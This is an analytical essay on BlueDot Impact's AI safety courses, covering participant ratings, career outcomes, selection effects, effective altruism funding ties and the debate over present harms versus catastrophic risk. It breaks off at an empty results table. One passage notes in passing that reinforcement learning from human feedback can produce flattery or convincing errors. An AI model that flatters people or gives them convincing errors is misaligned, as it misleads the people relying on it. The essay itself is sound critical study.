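Jones (2024) reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that participants in the March 2024 alignment course gave the core readings an average of 4.35 out of 5, across 6,118 ratings, and that 91% of those readings averaged above 4. Videos were rated highest. The lowest-rated items, at 3.7, were an article about the chip maker Nvidia and an introduction to mechanistic interpretability. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) found that every session in the following round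 averaged above 4 except the one on what alignment is.

| Alignment course | Attended last learning session | Submitted a project | Projects judged high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 44% | 17% | Not given |
| March 2024 | 71% or 74% | 36% | 42% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 56% |

Attendance improved greatly from early 2023 to March 2024, although the 2023 figure is an estimate and the two retrospectives give slightly different figures for March. Jones compares the March figures with completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses. This comparison favours BlueDot, because such courses usually let anyone enrol, whereas BlueDot selects its participants and puts them in small groups that expect them to attend.

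High ratings show that participants found a reading clear, interesting or useful, but not that it was fair. A persuasive one-sided essay may well score higher than a careful survey of a disagreement, and participants who don't know the opposing argument won't mark a course down for omitting it. The written comments could reveal more. One participant gave a very low rating because an article "just wasn't super convincing". Jones lists this among the feedback that was hard to act on, adding that many others had found the same article convincing. Someone checking the course for balance would have wanted to know which step of the article's argument the participant found unconvincing.

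BlueDot sent the March feedback survey to everyone it had accepted, including those who left early, and asked what wasn't great about the course. The most common complaint, in 16% of responses, was technical faults on the website. Another 6% wanted more technical content, and 1% thought there was too much about careers. Complaints about one-sidedness were not common enough to make the published list. This is modest evidence that few respondents minded, though BlueDot did not publish how many people responded or how many of them had dropped out. People also tend to answer an open question with annoyances they already have in mind, and missing arguments are easier to overlook than a website that loses their work.

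In the June interviews, BlueDot also tested understanding by asking people to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most explained the general idea correctly, including why the method can produce flattery or convincing errors, but few could describe the detailed steps.

It is harder to tell from these figures what participants came to believe. BlueDot Impact judged its June course partly on motivation. One common failure, it reported, was that participants didn't grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should be motivated to work on. Some facilitators had said the course wasn't clear enough about this focus, and the designers set out to fix that in the next round. But the published measures don't distinguish participants who didn't follow the argument from those who followed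 it and disagreed. A designer who treats both as failures will tend to revise the course towards agreement.

The retrospectives are unusually frank for an organisation's reviews of its own work. BlueDot Impact wrote the March ones mainly for itself, but lists possible funders among the people who might find them useful.

### Careers after the course

BlueDot Impact's best evidence about its course's effects concerns the jobs alumni took. The 2022 alignment course received 450 applications and made 342 offers, at a cost of about £440 per student. BlueDot estimated from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when they were accepted. In early 2024 it checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent alumni a survey. It counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time, which is 36%, although BlueDot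 gives 37%.

Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said on their application that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot claims only to have sped them up and made them more effective, based on their survey answers. The remaining 20 had planned a different career or had made no plans. BlueDot compared these plans with what the 20 did next and concluded that most of them would not otherwise be working on AI safety. The post's conclusion, however, credits the course with all 20. Even all 20 would be at most 6% of the people offered a place, a much smaller effect than the rise from 5% to 37% suggests.

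Even the figure of 20 may be too high or too low. AI safety grew quickly between 2022 and 2024, as public interest in AI rose and new jobs appeared, so some of these people might have found the field anyway. But the course may have kept some of the 85 from giving up. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants who did not get an offer and compared them with participants. The comparison would have been imperfect, since the organisers presumably rejected the weaker candidates, but better than none.

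One reader objected that the analysis equated working on AI safety with having an impact, and that it actually counted people who identify with the field. The objection also bears on framing, because whether the analysis counted someone who left the course to study discrimination by hiring software would have depended on how the person checking the profiles understood "AI safety".

Newer claims come with less detail. BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course, but it doesn't define such a role or explain how it counted them. A quarter of its 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, and the same page says only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. The 25% therefore probably covers only recent graduates or relies on a broad definition of "impactful". It can't be compared with the 2022 result, which covered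 everyone offered a place, whether or not they finished, and looked about two years later. BlueDot also now offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people changing career, which may do more than the course readings to help graduates get new jobs.

BlueDot Impact says in a job advertisement that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. After its first bootcamp for operations staff, it reported that 86% of ratings were five stars. It said its main measures of success were how many participants got jobs at the UK institute and whether graduates were working in AI safety about three months later. These are sensible measures for an organisation that wants to staff a field, but they can't show whether the people it places think alike.

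Surveys of participants' plans have the same limitation. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* covers 61 people who had finished AGISF. Most meant to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and many planned more reading or a further degree. In the 2021 round, participants reported an average 10% increase in their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety. They gave both the earlier and the later likelihood in a single form at the end. The organisers argued that applicants might exaggerate their interest to get a place if asked beforehand. That is reasonable, but people who have just enjoyed a course may also misremember how doubtful they were before it. Only 83 of the 168 participants had filled in the form by mid-November.

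### Who applies, who stays and who answers

Selection begins at the application stage. Jones (2024) reports in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that about 60% of the people accepted for BlueDot's March 2024 course had come on somebody's recommendation. Twenty percent of them came through the effective altruism community, and another 15% through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the same movement. BlueDot accepted 58% of applicants who had heard of the course through 80,000 Hours and 63% of those from LessWrong, the forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared. It accepted only 14% of those who came from its LinkedIn advertisements.

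BlueDot did not score applicants by source. Jones suggests that applicants from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong did well because they were more likely to be "aligned with our framing of working on AI safety" and had thought about their path to impact. They also submitted more high-quality projects than most, so BlueDot may have been selecting people who would use the course well. But an applicant who doubts that AI is especially dangerous will struggle to describe a path to reducing the danger, so even a fair-minded selector could turn away sceptics without meaning to. Many sceptics would also never apply to a course like AI Safety Fundamentals, which promised peers "excited to help mitigate risks".

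Drop-out rates varied with how participants found the course. The average in March was 17%, but it was 33% among the small number who came through LinkedIn and 7% among those who used a search engine. Nobody published why people left, but most reasons probably had more to do with time than with the readings.

Suppose 100 people start a course, 30 of them doubtful about AI risk, and nobody changes their mind. If half of the doubters leave and only a tenth of the others do, 15 doubters and 63 others remain. The share of doubters has fallen from 30% to 19%, so a survey at the last session would make the course look persuasive. The apparent effect would be larger still if the remaining doubters were also less likely to fill in the survey.

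### A survey that could detect narrowing

A better test would ask applicants, before the first reading, questions on which informed people disagree, such as how likely AGI is within ten years, how likely a catastrophe is if it arrives, how to divide a fixed budget between present harms and future risks, and which research approaches deserve more money. Applicants would also write the best argument they could against their own view. BlueDot would then pick its acceptable applicants as usual and draw lots to decide who started now and who waited for the next round. Both groups would answer the same questions at the end of the course and again a year later. The researchers would pay people to answer and would count them in their assigned group even if they dropped out after one session.

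A change in the average answer would show whether the course moved people towards a position. Narrowing is a change in the spread of the answers, which statisticians measure as the variance:

Effect on spread = (variance after − variance before, course group) − (variance after − variance before, waiting group)

A negative result would mean that the course had made people's views more alike, beyond any effect of news that reached both groups. This alone would not make the course unfair, because people's answers should converge when they learn a fact. Convergence on a question that still divides experts would be more worrying, particularly if participants got no better at stating the opposing case.

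The test would need a fairly large intake. With about 175 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a 0.3 standard deviation shift in the average, but they could reliably detect a narrower spread only if the variance fell by about a third. The 450 applications received in 2022 would have been just about enough if most of the applicants had been suitable.

The researchers should also check whether participants say what they think. They could randomly assign half of them to answer anonymously to an outside researcher and the other half to answer under their own names to BlueDot. If the named answers were much closer to the course's position, that would suggest the data scientist's "compatible" mode is a common habit, and the warm comments in end-of-course surveys would deserve less weight.

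## What fieldwork and reporting found about the role of effective altruism

Much of the pressure the Finnish data scientist felt to be convinced came from her own ties to effective altruism. Some critics think the movement also shapes the beliefs of participants without such ties. They say it funds the courses and supplies many of the students, and that the other participants pick up its way of thinking without noticing.

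This charge combines several claims, each of which could be true without the others. The courses and the effective altruism movement might share founders and funders, they might draw on the same pool of people, or the teaching might depend on the movement's assumptions about which problems matter and why. A church can found a hospital and staff it from its own congregation without affecting how the surgeons set a broken leg. Similarly, evidence about who founded and staffs the courses can't settle whether their teaching depends on the movement's assumptions.

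### What the Princeton researchers studied

In spring 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University began tracing where the ideas behind AI safety had come from and how they were spreading. In their study, published in 2024 in *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet, they examined how the "AI safety epistemic community" develops and maintains itself through social, intellectual and organisational practices. They define an epistemic community as a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They also use the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's term "epistemic culture" for the habits by which such a group produces and passes on knowledge. Both terms are neutral, and other groups, such as particle physicists, also have epistemic cultures.

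In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, Ahmed (2023) reported that her team read the founding texts on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future, and traced their links to longtermism and effective altruism. They also identified the research, fellowships, community building and new institutions that donors were funding, and described what the money had produced. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she said they had started with the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, until the business went bankrupt. This was a sensible starting point because the field depends on a few donors, but it leads mostly to people whom effective altruists chose to fund. A safety engineer at a car company who had never heard of the movement would be unlikely to appear.

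The team then examined four sites. The first is online community-building, which includes forums such as LessWrong and the careers advice of 80,000 Hours, and can take a reader of *Superintelligence* from a discussion thread to a job at OpenAI. The second is AI forecasting, in which professionals predict when a model will reach a certain score on a benchmark. If a model reaches it earlier than predicted, some people in the field treat that as a reason to spend more on safety research. The third is safety research itself, from alignment to protecting systems against rare but disastrous events. The fourth is prize competitions, which offered up to $1 million and which organisers increasingly held within ordinary computer science conferences.

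The paper's four sites do not include courses, but it opens with something close to one. An imagined undergraduate joins a student organisation, reads *Superintelligence* there, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the community behind these decisions is also shaping how companies, journalists and policymakers think about AI. Ahmed and her colleagues say this approximates a very real path, but the example is an illustration and not evidence of what AGISF or BlueDot taught.

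Ahmed observed that a growing number of newcomers have no affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism, but she thinks they must still pass through institutions shaped by that epistemic culture. If she is right, counting the effective altruists in a discussion group is a poor measure of the movement's influence, because a course full of outsiders could still teach them all the movement's way of ranking problems. Assessing that influence would require examining the teaching itself.

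Effective altruists in the field would be hard to count, because a survey question about affiliation would miss some people who take part in the community. Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. She had also met people who wore the movement's branded clothing while saying that they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community. These impressions probably come from a second project, on the working practices of people in alignment, which she ran with the same colleagues and which Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy presented alongside the first.

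In her 2023 essay, Ahmed also asked whether the ideas behind AI safety might become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other views. Others have since cited this more like a finding. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes Ahmed's study as an ethnography that identified monoculture risks and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. By Ahmed's account, the work mostly involved reading texts and following grants. That is good evidence of who is connected to whom, but weaker evidence of how much those people disagree.

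### A recruiting drive at Stanford

In July 2023 the *Washington Post* published a report on AI safety groups at American universities, and the *Anchorage Daily News* reprinted it. The report quotes Ahmed, who has said that her team's work partly inspired it, so the study and the report aren't fully independent, although the reporter also had names, emails and sums of money.

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and a major funder of effective altruist causes. It had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing talent to work on rogue AI, including grants for think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes and research as well as student groups. A new fellowship offered undergraduate leaders of campus groups annual pay of up to $80,000. It also gave them $14,500 towards health insurance, and their groups could claim expenses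 of up to $100,000 a year. Within a year and a half, AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, and many of their leaders were on the fellowship.

Gabriel Mukobi, then a student, was the organiser at Stanford. He had cared mainly about animal welfare, and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. Then he joined the university's effective altruism club, and AI began to improve quickly. In summer 2022 he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment, with a drawing of a tree in which a broad set of students was the soil and the group would "funnel" the most promising up through the trunk. He wrote that, to protect the group's reputation, "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors."

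That September he emailed Stanford's student lists about a for-credit, student-led seminar on AI safety. He promised free boba tea at a 30-minute introduction and described two possible futures, one without disease or poverty and one in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power. The email didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism. By the time the article appeared, 100 students had completed the group's discussions on introductory and intermediate alignment.

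Critics can read the Stanford email's omission of effective altruism as concealment. In the Overthink interview, Ahmed recommends the work of Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes "public" effective altruism, with widely shared causes such as animal welfare, from a "core" of more contestable ideas about AI and the far future. On her account, the public causes help to bring in the core ideas. The Stanford email doesn't fit this very well, because it stated the contestable idea openly and left out the movement's name. The omission may even count against the charge that the seminar was recruiting for effective altruism, since an organiser who wanted new members would have had to mention the movement at some point. However, students deciding whether to trust a reading list had a fair interest in knowing who was paying the people who chose it. BlueDot did better in its 2023 advertisement,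 which told applicants that it had come out of Cambridge's effective altruism group.

The plan to avoid "unaligned" professors is more troubling than the missing label. Professors who doubt the case for AI risk are the people most likely to notice a weak step in the reading, and Mukobi was proposing to build up the group without seeking them out. There are innocent reasons for this, since a student club has limited time and a hostile professor can do it real damage.

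The *Post* report is about campus groups and mentions the course only once, as an "AI Safety Fundamentals" curriculum by an OpenAI employee, presumably Ngo, that student leaders could use. The report therefore isn't evidence of how BlueDot ran its own groups, but it does describe one setting where students encountered this kind of material.

Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, objected to how the field vets its ideas. He had noticed that online forums work as a kind of peer review, in which authors rewrite their posts in response to comments. He liked how readable the posts were, but thought the process lacked the precision of expert review. "There's a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out," he told the *Post*. Ngo's edit to the passage on deception came out of this kind of review, which worked because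 an experienced machine learning practitioner wrote a long essay. A journal editor would have sought out a reviewer like her, but forums rely on volunteers, and most specialists who find a field's writing odd stop reading it.

### Who pays for the courses now

Open Philanthropy also paid for the courses directly. It supported BlueDot in June 2022 and recommended a further £300,000 (about $389,000) in July 2023, less than a thousandth of what the *Post* said the talent pipeline had cost. It filed the grant under growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction. The funder was candid about wanting more people working on a problem it had already chosen, whereas an education funder would usually want students to learn a subject.

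The next grant was over ten times larger. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* lists it as £3,867,018, or about $4.98 million, over two years. BlueDot Impact says it raised $5 million in 2024, so a single funder may have supplied nearly all of that year's money. The final amount may have been lower. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, an entry in an online catalogue of grants, lists $2,468,511 and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. This is almost exactly half the original figure, which is consistent with the grant having stopped after one year.

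The 2023 and 2024 grants total between $2.9 million and $5.4 million, depending on which figure for 2024 is right. That is 4% to 8% of the $71 million that BlueDot Impact says it had raised by 2026. Most of the rest probably arrived in 2025 or later, and the earlier grants are not evidence of who gave it. BlueDot plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

The main funder, Open Philanthropy, has also changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, an increase of over 50%, and took the new name to reflect its growing work with several donors. More donors could mean more varied priorities, unless they all rely on the same advisers.

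BlueDot is a separate organisation from the effective altruism movement, but the two still have ties. BlueDot Impact's exhibitor profile for a 2024 effective altruism conference is labelled "Effective Altruism Infrastructure", although its description is about emerging technologies and the shortage of people to steer them. In 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised BlueDot's Rapid Grants, typically $50 to $10,000 for people in the BlueDot network who want to do concrete AI safety work. The board classed the grants as a route to both direct impact and "Direct/increased engagement with EA".

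That tag is almost the only sign here of people moving from BlueDot into the movement. Moves in the other direction are much better documented. Mukobi went from an effective altruism club to running an AI safety group, and a good part of BlueDot's March 2024 intake came through the effective altruism community or 80,000 Hours. So the evidence supports the claim that the movement recruits for the courses. It gives much less support to the reverse, partly because BlueDot's published results count jobs in AI safety and not new effective altruists.

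A recent Transformer essay on the field's insularity says that effective altruism makes up a small part of global health and animal welfare work but dominates AI safety, partly because effective altruists took up the problem so early. The criticism is especially telling because Transformer discloses that its own primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which had put more than $205 million towards "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. The essay describes MATS and ARENA, two programmes that train alignment researchers, as dependent on a tight circle of donors close to the movement, and doesn't mention BlueDot. It argues that when funders and researchers share offices, friends and sometimes homes in a handful of cities, they can mistake groupthink for truth.

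The author's example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks, whose own introductory course takes a broader engineering approach, has called that interest misguided and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, donors could affect what beginners study without reviewing any syllabus. Their support would draw more people into a line of research, and course designers who want to cover the active areas would then include it. Mechanistic interpretability is one of the five areas in *Technical AI Safety*. In BlueDot's partial defence, its 2024 alignment course assigned a long attack on the usefulness of interpretability as a main reading, which a course that only passed on its funders' enthusiasms would have left out.

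Some readers thought the essay too sweeping. One who replied to Transformer said that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, that MATS sponsors NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and that the criticisms apply much less to research on AI governance. The reader also said that the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had worked closely with those who argue that AI is a normal technology. These claims come from one commenter, but they are easy to check, and they suggest that the field is less insular than the essay implies.

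### Whether the argument needs the movement

Steve Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine and infectious disease, thought that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns about AI. Since 2018, he and Edwards had taught a first-year class on how to prevent human extinction, covering pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy later gave them more than $1.5 million to set up a research initiative on existential risk. Luby came to be persuaded by the arguments about AI and rearranged his lessons to emphasize the imminent dangers. Edwards accepted that there should be room for AI safety but still thought climate change was the bigger threat. They disagreed despite sharing a class and a funder, though professors with secure reputations are harder to sway than a 19-year-old offered a salary.

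When the reporter told Mukobi that some people consider the movement cultish, he said he understood the concerns. He also stopped his group from giving away *Superintelligence* after an old racist message by its author, Nick Bostrom, came to light, though he regarded the message as Bostrom's failure and not the movement's. The article adds that some effective altruist literature welcomes doubters. The Global Challenges Project, which ran three-day workshops for students with all expenses paid, told visitors to its website that they were right to be sceptical. This would be stronger evidence of openness to doubt if the organisers could also say how many sceptics they had invited and how many were still sceptical afterwards.

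BlueDot's own answer is in a footnote. In his December 2024 essay on why BlueDot runs its courses, Jones mentions a philosophical debate about how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a merely enormous one. The debate is about future people. Suppose one disaster kills a billion people and another kills all eight billion. If only people alive now count, the second is eight times as bad. Now suppose that 800 billion more people would otherwise have lived, that they count equally, and that humanity recovers fully from the smaller disaster:

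(8 billion + 800 billion) ÷ 1 billion = 808

The second disaster is now 808 times as bad, and with a larger guess about the future the ratio could be in the millions. The "astronomical waste" argument, which Jones also mentions, takes this to the extreme by counting all the lives possible if humanity spread through space. Jones doesn't take a side, and says only that longtermism "is not required to be highly motivated by the threat of an AI catastrophe".

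He is right about that, since his expected-value calculation leaves out future generations. But dropping longtermism changes what a course should cover. A strict longtermist would give almost all the time to dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, while someone who counts only the living would also worry a good deal about disasters that most people survive. The current *AGI Strategy* course lists infrastructure collapse as one of its four pathways to harm, a choice that is easier to explain on the second view.

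But longtermism is only one idea within effective altruism, and the footnote does not remove the rest of the movement's reasoning. Jones multiplies the size of a problem by its probability, then asks how many people with the right skills are already working on it and whether society could recover if they failed. He calls reducing catastrophic AI risk "one of the most effective ways to positively impact the world's future" and tells participants that this is why they are taking the course. He refers readers who want more on AI catastrophes to 80,000 Hours. So students with no connection to effective altruism encounter its way of choosing problems in BlueDot's material, as Ahmed suggested newcomers would. This is the best evidence that the movement and the courses share assumptions as well as money and people.

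A course's use of this method is fairly modest evidence of effective altruism's influence, because insurers and emergency planners also multiply probability by damage. Effective altruism is more distinctive in asking how neglected a problem is, which is also the step most likely to go out of date. 80,000 Hours used to present AI safety as important and neglected, but Ahmed argues that it is no longer neglected because so much money is going into it. Jones could reply that $205 million is small beside what companies spend on building AI. Students need to know the method to take part in this debate, and a course that uses it without naming it makes that harder.

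None of this shows that the content is wrong. Whether a billionaire or a public university paid for the reading doesn't affect whether training can give a system a goal its designers didn't intend. The concern also has supporters whom no campus group recruited. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the March 2023 call for a pause, were prominent deep learning researchers long before Mukobi sent his emails. Their agreement doesn't make the concern correct either.

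A course's origin matters more where students can't check its content themselves. Someone with a technical background can follow an argument about reward and training and find any weak point. Nobody can check a reading list's omissions this way, or a judgement that one danger deserves a full session and another deserves none. Students have to trust the designers on those choices, so it helps to know who the designers are, who funds them and how they rank problems. *Transformer* made its disclosure in a single parenthesis, and a course could fit one into its first week without dropping a reading.

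## Whether the courses should give more time to AI ethics and present harms

One judgement that students have to take on trust is that harms from today's AI systems don't need a week of their own. A researcher on the harms of language technology questioned it in April 2023, when Edinburgh's effective altruism society advertised its reading group on safe AGI. In *Do better, now* the researcher listed six things the students could do straight away:

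- document any dataset they compile, including which groups of people it affects, its privacy risks, and what the annotators (the workers who label the data) earned
- publish a model card for each model, with its intended use, possible misuse and risks
- read the same documents for other people's datasets and models before reusing them, because a tool made for one task may not suit another
- ask who is missing from the data and which harms nobody is discussing
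- pay annotators fairly, and consider whether the work could hurt them, as repeated exposure to abusive content can
- avoid language models wherever truth matters, such as in literature reviews

Most of these are working habits that a course could include with little effort. The main alignment course of that period ended with a four-week project, and a participant who trained a small model for it could write a model card in an evening. The advice about literature reviews was written for the chatbots of early 2023 and is probably the most outdated. The question about missing harms goes further than the others, because students could ask it about their own reading list.

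The researcher also passed on a table from a newsletter about the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. It contrasts speculative risks with real ones:

| Subject | "Speculative" risk | "Real" risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Malicious disinformation | Overreliance on inaccurate tools |
| Work | Language models replacing all jobs | Centralised power and exploited labour |
| Safety | Long-term existential risks | Near-term security risks |

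The two columns are hard to keep separate. Jones, writing for BlueDot in 2024, counts disinformation among the harms AI already causes. Power concentration, which the newsletter put in the "real" column, is now one of the four dangers participants in *AGI Strategy* can choose to study.

### Whether present and future harms share a cause

Paul Edwards, who co-taught the Stanford class on human extinction, had expected students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. Some focused more on the possibility that AI becomes as smart as people and destroys them, according to the July 2023 article in the Anchorage Daily News. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, said, "The conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists said that the AI safety movement had drawn attention away from present harms and drowned out calls for remedies. Their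 examples of existing harms were racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage and models that use artists' work without paying for it.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response. But he said such harms arise for the same reason as the dangers his organisation worries about, which is that AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended.

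This works quite well for the mortgage example. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone likely to repay, and trains a system to copy its past decisions. If its staff used to turn down black applicants unfairly, the system will learn to do the same. The bank specified a goal that differed from what it wanted, which is outer misalignment. A far more capable system with a badly specified goal could fail for the same reason.

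Levine's reply doesn't work for the artists. A company that trains an image generator on their pictures without paying them gets the system it wanted, so aligning the system better with the company's intentions would not help them. It would not help underpaid annotators either. A course designer who accepts Levine's reply could therefore use biased lending instead of an invented example in an alignment session, without taking extra time. Copyright and pay would still need readings about companies, labour and law.

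Levine also said that others had neglected the theoretical risks, partly because these seemed speculative, and he compared them to pandemics before the coronavirus. The argument was reasonable in 2016, when Open Philanthropy began to prioritise the subject. By 2023 the organisation had spent nearly half a billion dollars bringing people into the field, so the argument needed newer evidence.

*Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risk in public debate, objects that the newspaper article was dismissive about existential risk. It makes the same objection to an editorial *Nature* had published a week before the article, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. This exchange was mostly about whose worries deserved news coverage, and it offers little guidance on how to divide a course between present harms and existential risk.

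### BlueDot's reasons and the sum behind them

In his December 2024 essay on why BlueDot runs its courses, Jones agrees that people should worry about current harms, since AI systems already make discriminatory decisions, help people scam the vulnerable, and create and spread disinformation. He then gives four reasons for building the courses around catastrophe.

He writes that far more people already work on current harms, and that many of these harms have partial solutions in place. Society can also usually recover from them, but recovering from an event that killed 80% of the world's population would be much harder. Many other courses cover near-term harms, but he says few cover catastrophic risk.

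The size of the possible catastrophe gives these reasons much of their force. Jones uses a 1% chance of a billion deaths as an example of a conservative estimate, but his own footnote mentions estimates as low as 0.01%. He also cites a median of 5% from a survey of machine learning researchers. With the billion deaths held fixed, the expected toll varies a good deal:

| Probability | Calculation | Expected deaths |
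|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 5% | 0.05 × 1,000,000,000 | 50,000,000 |

Even 100,000 expected deaths would justify a free course. The figure in the 5% row is probably too low even if the 5% estimate is right, because the researchers were estimating the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths.

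But these figures measure the size of the problem, and a course has to consider what its graduates could do about it:

Expected deaths prevented = probability × deaths × share of the risk that one person removes

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people, and one graduate's career removes a millionth of the risk. If the catastrophe has a 1% probability, that career prevents 10 expected deaths. If the probability is 0.01%, it prevents 0.1. Another graduate works on fixing a faulty medical system that contributes to 500 deaths a year. If she prevents 2% of them, she prevents 10 deaths every year. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody knows how much of the risk of AI catastrophe one career would remove.

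 Jones needs the claim about neglect for this reason. If few people work on a problem, the next person will probably make more difference.

Many present harms also don't involve deaths, so a calculation based on deaths leaves out someone who loses a mortgage or a fair hearing because of a bad algorithm. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, argues that this kind of calculation looks neutral but favours whatever is easy to count. Dignity and justice then get less weight than extinction because they are hard to quantify, which doesn't make them less important. The paper also objects that the probabilities are experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented, not frequencies like those of coin flips.

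It mainly criticises the longtermist version of the calculation, which multiplies a small probability by countless future generations. Jones doesn't do that, so much of the criticism is not about his argument, but the objection to the probabilities also applies to his 1% figure. His best defence is that BlueDot has to choose its subject somehow, and any choice assumes something about how great the danger is, even if the course designer refuses to estimate it.

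How much priority a problem deserves in someone's career also doesn't directly determine how much course time it should get. The first hour on a subject usually teaches more than the fifteenth. Driving instructors spend hours on parking, even though it causes very few deaths, because their students will have to park. So even someone who thinks catastrophe matters a thousand times more than biased lending could want a course to spend an hour on biased lending.

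### Whether others already cover present harms

Jones gives no figures for how many people work on current harms. He is probably right if the count includes fraud investigators, lawyers who bring discrimination cases, and bank staff who check lending models, though few of them would describe their work as AI ethics. A count of only researchers and campaigners might give a different result.

The evidence on funding doesn't support him. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy alone for safety research focused on alignment. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million to address current harms, without saying when they would spend it. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers one funder's past grants and the second is a joint pledge. But neither suggests that donors were neglecting catastrophic risk in favour of present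 harms.

The claim about partial solutions is fair, but it can support the opposite conclusion. Model cards and data documentation are partial solutions, and the researcher who wrote to the Edinburgh students was asking them to use what already existed. An hour of teaching may be better spent on a method that works but that many people skip than on an open problem, at least for participants who build models.

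Other courses do cover present harms. The first module of Georgia Tech's *CS 6603* covers AI's effects on individuals and society, including fairness, bias, legality and data collection. Duke University has a course on bias, fairness, justice and alignment, with readings from two academic conferences on AI and ethics. An AI ethics class on fairness at the University of Notre Dame assigned "Machine Bias", a well-known 2016 ProPublica investigation. The course also used the introduction to the report *On the opportunities and risks of foundation models*, which was also in week 1 of BlueDot's 2023 course.

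The other half of the claim, that catastrophic risk lacked courses, is harder to defend. When Jones published his essay, the Center for AI Safety had recently advertised a free online course on the subject, and many local groups were running courses from BlueDot's curricula. Edwards had said in 2023 that a postdoctoral fellow would lead an alignment class in Stanford's computer science department. In 2026, MIT AI Alignment ran a reading group on threat models, technical safety and policy. Jones could fairly answer that many of these groups depend on BlueDot's reading lists, so their courses are no reason for BlueDot to teach something else.

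Another problem with leaving present harms to other courses is that most students won't take two. Duke's course is for Duke students, and a software engineer elsewhere who finishes a free BlueDot course may never look for one on fairness. BlueDot also describes its courses as the main entry point to the AI safety field. Leaving out a neighbouring subject is easier to justify in a specialist course than in one that introduces people to the whole field.

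### What the survey experiments found

Gebru's charge depends on whether attention to one danger takes attention away from another. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two possibilities. If the total attention people give to AI's effects on society is fixed, every gain for AI safety is a loss for AI ethics. But alarm about AI safety might also make people take the whole subject more seriously, and AI ethics might receive enough of the extra attention to gain overall.

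Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks the early evidence supports the second possibility. Attention and resources for AI ethics appeared to rise in 2023 after the open letters about extinction, although many other things changed that year. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich (2023), in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing the problems that AI ethicists study. He also noticed that calls for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists.

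*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) is the largest test. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

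Each experiment assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about AI's immediate dangers and a third about its benefits, while the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone or politics.

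Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment was the most thorough because everyone rated every statement, rather than one from each category as in the first two.

The main results for the existential headlines are below. An effect is the change in the rating, in points on the scale. The three experiments tested 69 hypotheses in total, and some would look significant by luck, so the adjusted P value corrects for this. Researchers usually treat a value under 0.05 as significant.

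| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
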